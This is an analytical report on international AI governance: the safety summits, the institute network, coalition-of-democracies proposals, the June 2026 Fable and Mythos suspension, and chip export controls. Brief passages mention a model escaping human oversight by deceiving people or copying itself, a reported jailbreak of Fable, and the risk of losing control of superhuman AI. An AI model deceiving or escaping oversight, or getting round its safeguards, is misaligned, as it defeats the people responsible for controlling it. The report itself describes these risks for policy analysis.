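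Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then agreed to work on shared thresholds and to have proposals ready to discuss before the next summit in Paris. Their examples of severe risks included a model that could help someone make biological weapons and one that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. China attended but is not among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). So while President Biden was still in office, China was already missing from the first text in which governments agreed to work on defining limits.

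China was also not a party to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which led to the network of safety institutes. The network launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In their mission statement, the members planned to work on research, testing, shared guidance and the inclusion of other countries (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

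The American institute, part of the US standards agency NIST, became the network's first chair. NIST's (2024) fact sheet for the launch describes the first joint test, in which experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it made things up when answering from a given text. They found that small differences in method could change the results. This finding was useful because institutes can't rely on each other's tests until they agree on such details, but none of the three topics was a catastrophic risk. The network's first funding, just over $11 million, was for research on AI-generated content such as deepfakes.

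Donald Trump had won the US election two weeks before the San Francisco meeting, so the first assumption was in doubt before the network had properly started. USAID, the American foreign aid agency, was one of the funders, and the new administration began to dismantle it two months after the meeting.

### Paris, the new names and New Delhi

France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, leaving out the word "safety". Nearly 60 countries signed its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which was mostly about access to AI, open models, jobs and energy. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not mention the shared thresholds.

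This time China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, as Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. A British spokesman complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. The two countries seem to have refused for opposite reasons, as the Law Gazette pointed out, so Britain's refusal is poor evidence that it had lost interest in safety.

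Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute a few days later. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the word "safety" appears only in the network's old name, and ministers justify the work mainly by arguing that people will adopt AI if they trust it. But names are weak evidence of what an organisation does. All ten members stayed, including the United States, and Britain became the coordinator.

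The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was much larger, with about 300,000 visitors. At first 88 countries and international organisations signed its declaration, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that three more soon joined. The United States, China and Britain all signed. The full text, reprinted in Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), does not use the words "risk" or "safety". Its short passage on security favours "industry-led voluntary measures", and the declaration repeatedly describes its initiatives as voluntary.

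Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the American signature may still show some openness to voluntary cooperation. That is possible, but Washington gave up nothing by signing.

| Text | United States | China | UK | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
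| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Warned of catastrophic harm |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Promised work on shared thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | Noted earlier commitments, with no thresholds |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not mentioned |

The United States and China both signed only the first and last of these texts, and neither text limited what they could do.

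The shared view of catastrophic risk was probably weakening regardless of Trump's election. France had started planning its summit while Biden was president, and India wanted to talk about development. Brookings attributes the change of subject to many countries' fear of being shut out of AI's benefits. A Democratic president would probably have signed the Paris statement, but its text might well have been much the same.

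The fourth assumption did better than the others, but the voluntary commitment became a legal requirement through state laws, not through an agreement between governments as its supporters expected. Several of the companies that made the commitment in Seoul published their frameworks. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish one, and that December New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, though President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI. The EU also drew up a code of practice for general-purpose models, which most major AI companies have agreed to follow.

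### The United Nations and China's proposals

The United Nations avoids one weakness of the network of safety institutes, because it includes China. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and the Dialogue gives every government a place to discuss policy, but neither body can make rules. The UN scheduled the first Dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva.

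The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. The panel can work without American support, but it can't make American companies hand over their models. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that the UN also lacks the speed and technical skill to keep up with AI, and that its reliance on consensus leads to weak agreements.

President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the Chinese government published an action plan that treats the UN as the main forum. The plan calls for common safety standards and for helping developing countries with infrastructure and skills. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. Three days earlier, the White House had published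 its own action plan, which was about winning the AI race.

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that a Chinese-led effort will probably fail without equally strong American backing, because other countries need American chips and models and will not risk annoying Washington. This argument has been weaker since June 2026, when the US government cut off allied users of Anthropic's models even though they had done nothing to annoy it. Countries can also deal with both sides. The Southeast Asian group ASEAN discusses China's initiative with Beijing and technical standards with Washington, without fully adopting either country's approach. Still, most frontier developers are American, so an organisation without the United States could do little about the models that worried governments at Bletchley.

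### Whether rules have to wait for a crisis

Leicht argues more broadly that the right political moment for preventive governance may never come. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it needs little from other governments on AI. Effective checks could require both the United States and China to expose secrets about their best models, including the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Middle powers have little leverage, and the two leading countries may suspect that any plan from a middle power is an attempt to catch up.

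Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. When the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, it put India in the second. Leicht thinks a government that understood the stakes would have fought hard over its tier, but he saw very little of this.

Even a good compromise might not last through the negotiations. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about consumer products. Then ChatGPT made AI a political subject, senior politicians reopened settled questions, and the law almost failed. A treaty would take years to negotiate, and governments could change their minds about AI several times in that time.

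Leicht therefore expects governments to make narrow deals after something has gone wrong, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack or the spread of a dangerous system to a rogue group. His precedents are the 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the powers signed once Britain could no longer afford the arms race and America had little need for more ships. He wants researchers to prepare short proposals now, with parts that work separately, so that leaders can choose among the parts in a crisis meeting. He also wants more governments to understand AI before then. He cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning, because politicians who wanted to punish Germany ignored the experts.

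Chatham House similarly expects a durable system to emerge only when the political harm from doing nothing clearly outweighs the burden of coordinating. It emphasizes the gap between companies and governments more than Leicht does. Britain gave its safety institute £100 million over two years, a generous budget for a regulator but less than major AI companies spend in a week.

The record of the summits mostly supports them. The governments that signed at Bletchley had seen warnings but no disaster, and they soon moved on to other topics. But waiting for a crisis also rests on assumptions. The crisis must be bad enough to change minds but mild enough to leave time for a deal. Governments must also agree on what caused it, and Chatham House itself argues that they increasingly can't agree on basic facts. After a large cyberattack, Washington and Beijing might blame each other and speed up AI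 development.

Deals made under pressure also don't always last. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, and Trump left the Iran deal in 2018. Leicht acknowledges the failure of the Iran deal, which is partly why he wants better preparation.

The Iran deal also depended on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had decades of experience by 2015. The negotiators could give the agency new tasks without inventing nuclear inspection during the talks. This is a good reason to build technical bodies early, even if Leicht is right that governments won't sign a treaty until later.

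### What survived the summits

The institutes are still working together. They met in Seoul in July 2026 and finished their first joint guidance, which is for independent organisations that test AI models. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the British institute AISI, the guidance covers how to choose suitable tests, keep results comparable and get a model to show its full abilities. The United States is still a member, and the guidance builds on a document from the American agency NIST. The next guidance will focus particularly on AI agents.

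Scientific reporting has also continued. The Bletchley summit led to the International AI Safety Report, in which a panel headed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do and how it could cause harm. Bengio presented the latest edition at the New Delhi summit, whose declaration left out risk.

In RAND's terms, American political support was a load-bearing assumption for shared thresholds but not for technical exchange. The exchange now serves as a hedge, because if governments suddenly wanted limits on AI, they would have some common methods and officials who already knew each other. The hedge is weakest with China, which still isn't in the network. It also depends on companies letting the institutes test their models.

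### Similar rules without a grand bargain

Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), researchers at Cambridge, argue in *Pragmatic pluralism* that people who watch only Washington, Beijing and the summits miss most of the cooperation. They studied 327 documents on AI from 2015 to 2024, drawn from the African Union, ASEAN, the G20 and APEC, a forum of Pacific economies that includes both the United States and China. They used a language model for a first sorting by theme and then checked the quotations by hand. All four bodies gave priority to the same ten themes, including education, jobs, climate and gender equality.

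The bodies often seek the same result by different methods, which the researchers call functional equivalence. On transparency, for example, APEC relies on officials to approve and oversee AI decisions, and ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms, while the G20 asks its members to follow common principles. Turobov (2026) argues in *Beyond the AI arms race* that such convergence can outlast a change of government because it comes from shared problems rather than negotiation. If he is right, this kind of cooperation does not depend on continuity of American policy, the first assumption behind the summits.

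But a shared list of priorities doesn't show that governments have passed similar rules, or that anyone obeys them. The ten themes also leave out catastrophic risk. Functional equivalence suits problems that each country can manage for its own citizens, such as explaining why an algorithm refused someone a loan. It works less well for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because one country with weak rules could put all the others at risk.

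## A coalition of democracies that keeps the lead in AI

The summits admitted almost every government, and the participants could agree on very little. A coalition of democracies would start smaller, with states that already trust one another. They would share AI technology among themselves and deny it to rivals to keep the lead. The strategy's two best-known advocates, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, both once worked at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner is now an investor, and Amodei left to co-found Anthropic.

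### Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead"

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the geopolitics chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the US-led force in the 1991 Gulf War, which had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let the leading side destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

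Aschenbrenner wants democracies to have this power because a dictator could use it to rule forever. His other reason is safety. Developers might need to slow down at a critical moment, for instance to spend six months making sure they can control a rapidly improving system. A country two years ahead could do that, but one only two months ahead would probably keep going for fear of losing.

He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", at least in the early years of superintelligence. Any government that took AI seriously enough to sign would also see how much it could gain by cheating, and a few months of secret work might be enough to win. So he wants the democracies to pull ahead first. Once they were clearly going to win, they would offer to share the peaceful benefits with China and stay out of its internal affairs if China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous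 technology.

His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries agreed not to build the bomb and got help with civilian nuclear power. But when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and had negotiated the treaty with the United States. The treaty looks more like a bargain between rivals who could destroy each other than an offer from a winner.

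### Amodei's coalition

Amodei developed his version over three essays. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) he called it an "entente". The democracies would secure their supply of chips, scale up quickly and slow their adversaries. They would then use their military superiority as a threat and the benefits of AI as an incentive. He hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with the democracies permanently as far ahead as they were when the Soviet Union fell.

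*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) expresses more concern about the democracies themselves. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the actor most likely to use AI to seize power, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Today's rulers need many people to carry out their orders, and some refuse. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove that check in any country. Amodei would therefore let democracies use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", which rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home.

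Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), turned this into a plan with six parts:

- **Supply chain:** Members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and together deny them to adversaries.
- **Safety rules:** Members adopt compatible rules for testing models, and their police and intelligence services work together against misuse, such as terrorists trying to build biological weapons.
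- **Benefits:** Members use trade and regulation to spread AI's gains, for example by aligning how they approve new drugs.
- **Mutual defence:** Members jointly produce enough AI cyberdefences, drones and secure computing to protect one another.
- **Repression:** Members reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards against it.
- **Jobs:** Members coordinate economic support if AI puts many people out of work.

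The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and then admit other countries that met its standards. As it grew, the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out would both increase, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

This last step resembles the old hope that trade would make China democratic, except that Amodei would make governments accept limits on repression before they got the chips. The European Union has used this approach with some success, since countries in Eastern Europe reformed their courts and elections to join. It had much less influence over Hungary, already a member, after Viktor Orbán's government began to weaken the courts and the press. Amodei's plan has no rule for a member that backslides, and it leaves each country "full authority over its own affairs".

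### What the plan depends on

At least five assumptions are load-bearing:

- The leading state is a democracy and stays one. If it isn't, the coalition is arming the kind of government it was meant to contain.
- The leader shares with its allies, who would otherwise give up trade with China and get little in return.
- Allies want to join, because the leader can't control the supply chain alone. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands, for example.
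- A lead buys time for safety, and somebody uses that time.
- Rivals who are falling behind don't respond dangerously.

Amodei's promise to share covers chips and chipmaking equipment, but he doesn't say that members must have access to each other's frontier models. Most members would need that access because they have no comparable models of their own. This omission mattered within two days of the essay's publication.

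### The Fable and Mythos suspension

Anthropic's Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, so the company had given it only to selected organisations. Fable 5 was the public version, with the same underlying abilities and more safeguards. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter about both models from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company now needed a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to foreigners in the United States. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

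The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told White House officials that researchers had found one for Fable. An official told Axios that the administration had already asked Anthropic, without success, to hold back the models. The official wanted them locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

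Anthropic disputed the danger in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), describing the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, as Amodei had just proposed, but wanted them to use a transparent legal process. The government published too little evidence for outsiders to judge whether the jailbreak was serious.

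The British government asked for an exemption over the following weekend. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* repeats a Telegraph report in which a source said there was "zero chance" of one, and says officials expected any relaxation to apply worldwide. DW also reported that Washington had turned Britain down. Refusing Britain on security grounds was strange, because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

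The subject came up again that week at the G7 summit in Evian, France, where India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. Diplomats also talked with Lutnick about access for "trusted partners" but had not settled whether these would be countries or companies, according to Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*.

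Politicians with very different views drew the same lesson. Rennolds collected their reactions in *'Wake-up call'*. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others could unplug any system France did not control. The far-right Dutch politician Geert Wilders wanted Fable back and called for the Netherlands to develop its own models faster.

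In late June the government let Anthropic release Mythos to more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls completely on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities future frontier models to test before release. Anthropic also agreed to develop a common scale with other companies for how serious a jailbreak is.

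This episode supports only limited conclusions, because the controls lasted 18 days and no coalition existed whose rules they could break. City AM reported that the US government had originally wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether and was not targeting Britain or Europe. After the controls ended, Anthropic also resumed its plan to give Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

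However, the order separated Americans from foreigners, whereas Amodei's plan separates allies from adversaries. A British hospital and a Chinese army laboratory came under the same rule. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) argues that this "brands allies as adversaries". Cameron Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance. He recalls that President Obama reassured Americans by saying one programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed everybody else. Obama's administration later added safeguards for foreigners, but the EU's highest court has still struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States.

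Sharing may also weaken without an order. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic did not let Britain's institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, though it gave access to comparable American organisations (as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Anthropic has not publicly explained why. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming more protectionist.

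### Whether allies still want to join

Many governments were already trying to depend less on American AI. By Kerry's count, 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 "sovereign AI" projects, meant to give them more control over the technology they use. The suspension made this more urgent. Nolan reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) that a German member of the European Parliament wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Singapore. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios that the suspension made the government's programme for exporting American AI irrelevant (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

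Yet while the restrictions were still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply of chips and critical minerals. An executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't".

They have few alternatives. The United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Nolan cites. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Anton Leicht says that Chinese models anyone can download are an attractive back-up for some uses, but that no country is close enough to the United States in chips or data centres to worry Washington.

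So allies will probably join, but partly because they have to. Countries that join for that reason may sign declarations but still resist when the coalition asks for something expensive, such as giving up sales to China. Pax Silica also doesn't require its members to be democracies. They include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which Freedom House rates Not Free. The supply-chain part of Amodei's plan is therefore taking shape without the part that limits repression.

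### Whether the leader is still a democracy

The V-Dem Institute downgraded the United States from "liberal democracy" to "electoral democracy". An electoral democracy chooses its government in free multiparty elections. A liberal democracy also has courts, a legislature and individual rights strong enough to restrain the government between elections. Freedom House still rates the United States Free, so a coalition that required a Free rating would admit the United States, its own leader, while one that required V-Dem's top category would not. The opposition's victory in the November 2026 elections is consistent with either rating.

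For this plan, limits on a government's power between elections matter at least as much as the elections themselves. These limits are supposed to stop a government from using surveillance systems or automated weapons against its own people. Amodei wrote in January that such safeguards were "gradually eroding in some democracies", but did not name any.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is about those safeguards. The company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which could severely limit its federal contracts. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), describes two conflicting rulings. In August a federal court in California found that a designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.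 In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the designation still stood in mid-November.

The government's position does not prove that it plans to spy on Americans. An elected government has some reason to object when a supplier decides which military operations its product may support. But Amodei's coalition would require members to have safeguards against these uses, and the United States, which would lead it, has penalised a company for insisting on them. The California ruling is some evidence that American courts can still restrain the government.

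### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner thought a two-year lead would be healthy and a two-month lead would leave no margin. The actual lead is much closer to two months. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that China was about six months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated that the best downloadable model, which is Chinese, trailed the best public American models by about three months. A six-month pause would use up either lead.

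These figures compare models that companies have released. The United States is further ahead in chips and data centres, which could widen the gap in models later, but theft could close it just as quickly. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that the labs' security was so poor that China could steal their best methods or the finished models.

A lead also helps safety only if someone chooses to use it to slow down. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge through a national project, but so far private companies are in charge, and they compete with each other as well as with China. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, are both hurrying to sell shares to the public. A big lead over China doesn't give either company much reason to wait for the other.

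The events of June were a small, imperfect test. President Trump was saying that America was far ahead when the government asked a company to hold back its models for security reasons, and the company released them anyway. After the government imposed controls, more than 170 technology executives signed an open letter warning that these "risked America's AI leadership" while China was advancing quickly, DW reported. Many of the critics thought the jailbreak was trivial, and they might accept a pause over something more serious. But if people describe a pause of a few weeks as a threat to the lead, a six-month pause will be very hard to defend.

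### How rivals might respond

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the strategy is against America's security interests. Nobody yet knows how to control AI much smarter than people, so the winner of the race could lose control of what it had built, and it would hardly matter which country had won. Aschenbrenner would reply that a lead gives the winner time to solve this problem, so the two disagree about how hard control is and how long the lead lasts.

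The security dilemma leads to a different objection. *Against Aschenbrenner* calls his account of an unavoidable race "performative", meaning that it helps create the danger it describes. The paper draws on research by Nathan Sears, who found that governments failed to remove several threats to humanity in the twentieth century because they treated the threats as matters of national defence. If American leaders say that superintelligence brings total dominance and that they must have it first, Chinese leaders have good reason to believe them and race harder.

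Defenders of the coalition usually reply that China will race anyway, so restraint would only give away the lead. Aschenbrenner told his readers to assume a full Chinese effort. But he also wrote of what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI" (AI that matches people at most mental work), which implies that the party had not yet done so in 2024. Loudly declaring a race could draw the party's attention to AGI. Analysts still disagree about whether China is racing to superintelligence, and the case for the coalition is much weaker if it isn't.

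Aschenbrenner accepts that a rival who is losing might attack American data centres while it still can. His deal is meant to prevent this, but he would offer it only when American victory was certain. The temptation to attack would be greatest just before then. China would also have to trust the winner to keep its promise once nobody could enforce it.

Amodei makes that trust harder to establish. Aschenbrenner would guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs, whereas *The Adolescence of Technology* recommends helping democracies to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Amodei also raises the possibility that nobody should accept autocracy once AI is powerful enough. He has a serious reason, which is that people living under a dictatorship might never be able to overthrow it if two blocs with equally strong AI left each other alone. But a Chinese official who read both authors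 could reasonably conclude that the offer of non-interference would not last.

### Verification and legitimacy

Jordan Ryan, a former UN official, argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026) that a coalition is poorly suited to the problem, because a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whatever side their government was on. Inspectors also need access to the places where the danger is, and some of those places will be outside the coalition. States are more likely to obey rules they helped write, yet developing countries appear in Amodei's plan mainly as recipients of benefits. Ryan wants a UN process on verification, and eventually a body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

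He concedes that this is difficult. Governments spent about a decade negotiating inspections for the treaty banning biological weapons, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Ryan treats this as a reason to start early. Amodei, who thinks powerful AI may be only a year or two away, could answer that another decade of negotiation would take too long. He is sceptical about most international cooperation on AI but makes an exception for biological weapons, because dictators don't want large terrorist attacks either.

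A coalition could in principle do some of what Ryan asks by publishing its safety tests and inviting outsiders to use them. But denying chips to rivals works against this, because China has little reason to open its data centres to inspectors from a group whose stated aim is to keep it behind.

### Commercial and political motives

Yao Xu and Guo Borui, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, question Amodei's motives for proposing the plan. In *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), they argue that compulsory testing would suit Anthropic, which already pays for such tests, but would burden start-ups and universities. They also argue that a reputation for safety would help the company sell its shares. They read the call for a democratic coalition as an attempt to repair relations with the Trump administration, and they note that Amodei would ban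 fully autonomous weapons only at home. In their view, the suspension showed that the attempt to repair relations had failed.

The commercial argument is partly right, because denying chips to China would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But the testing rules would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which most start-ups and universities would not reach if lawmakers set it high enough. The political argument is weaker. A company trying to please the administration would probably not have fought the Pentagon over surveillance, condemned chip sales that the president supported or released Fable after officials asked it to wait.

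Yao and Guo work at a Chinese state university, and Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund that bets on AI. Both positions come with pressures that could bias their claims about China and the American lead, which is a good reason to check those claims against independent evidence.

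## Export controls on AI chips

Governments have tried denying chips to rivals for longer than any other part of the coalition plan. Export controls are government limits on selling or giving goods, software or access to foreigners. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to restrict China's supply of AI chips and the machines that make them. This strategy requires a handful of countries to keep cooperating, but it doesn't require a treaty with China or a formal alliance of democracies.

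### Why governments control chips

Developers need data, methods and compute to train a model. Data and methods spread easily, since anyone can copy a file or read a paper, but compute comes from chips that very few companies can make.

American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project patterns onto silicon with light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells these machines, and it depends on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. Japanese and American companies make much of the other chipmaking equipment. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that supply data quickly enough to keep the processor busy. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's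 Globalization Playbook*, from the conservative think tank American Compass, calls the American and allied advantage in chipmaking equipment "decisive".

A limit on chips becomes a limit on training through simple arithmetic:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × time

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, and that a model in 2030 might need millions. A developer with a tenth as many chips has to train for ten times as long, train a smaller model or find a more efficient method. Training for ten times as long is rarely worthwhile, because the model would be out of date before it was finished.

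### The rules since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration banned sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. According to American Compass, the aim was to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in computing power. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips that it could still sell, and a year later the administration banned those too.

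The limits on equipment would have failed if only American companies had followed them. Japan restricted exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment from July 2023. The Netherlands had never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and in September 2023 it began requiring export licences for the company's best machines of the previous generation.

President Biden's last major export control on AI chips, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, covered the whole world. Eighteen close partners could buy chips freely, China and Russia could buy almost none, and most other countries, including NATO allies Poland and Portugal, faced caps. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

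President Trump's policy on chip sales to China has changed several times. In April 2025 his administration blocked the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and that summer it let sales resume in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December he agreed to sales of the much faster H200 for a 25 per cent share. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judged that H200s would, in the short term, help Chinese companies make up their shortage of training compute. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress calculated that Chinese labs could use chips of that generation to build training clusters as capable as American ones at about 50 per cent higher cost.

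Congress is now trying to make the rules stricter and harder for a president to change. Three bills joined the annual defence bill in July 2026, a move that Beijing called a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed to keep them in the final version. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what they would do:

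- **AI OVERWATCH Act:** This would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies from using such chips remotely in foreign data centres, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- **Chip Security Act:** The Commerce Department would have to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. Inspectors could later use similar tracking to verify a treaty.
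- **MATCH Act:** This would restrict the sale and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment, and give allies 150 days to bring their own rules into line.

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, critical minerals and energy. The group takes a different approach, choosing members for what they can contribute. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, for example, are undemocratic but have money and energy for data centres. Singapore, another member, is only Partly Free. Taiwan took part in the launch but was not among the first signatories. The group's declaration is not legally binding, so members have no duty to copy American export controls.

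| Measure | Start | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | October 2022 | In force, with many changes |
| Japanese and Dutch equipment limits | July and September 2023 | In force |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Never took full effect |
| Permission to sell H200s to China | December 2025 | Still possible case by case, but Nvidia has stopped selling them |
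| Pax Silica | December 2025 | Active, without binding duties |
| OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts | Joined the defence bill in July 2026 | Close to passing, but not yet law |

### Whether Washington and its allies keep to the policy

The controls can produce a lasting lead only if allies keep matching them, Washington keeps its policy steady, China cannot replace the chips soon, Taiwan stays at peace, and a shortage of compute keeps Chinese models behind.

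The allies have been fairly reliable so far. The Netherlands was one of the eight European countries that Trump threatened with tariffs over Greenland, yet it kept its controls. The controls cost ASML a lot of business, although China still accounts for about 20 per cent of its revenue this year. The Dutch have limited freedom to refuse, because ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a way to restrict the machines' sale. But under the MATCH Act, Washington would ask allies to give up more income only months after the June suspension of Anthropic's models gave them a reason to doubt American promises. American Action Forum, a think tank, points out that European and Asian controls have usually been looser than American ones, so foreign companies could take sales that American companies had to give up.

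American policy has been much less steady, going from banning the H20 to approving a far better chip in eight months. A law would be harder to reverse than a presidential decision, but the proposed Blackwell ban might last only 18 months. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from that year's defence bill.

Enforcement is also weak. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Huang admitted to senators that people were smuggling Nvidia's chips into China, which he had long denied. One customer under investigation, the Singapore company Megaspeed, had not wanted Nvidia to look at some of the chips in its data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. At the same hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely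 in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Border checks can't stop this because the chips never enter China.

### Whether China can replace the chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that it will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, Epoch also converts both totals into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. By that measure, Huawei would make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. In testimony to Congress in June, David Feith quoted an IFP estimate that Huawei's output would be 1 to 2 per cent of all American production.

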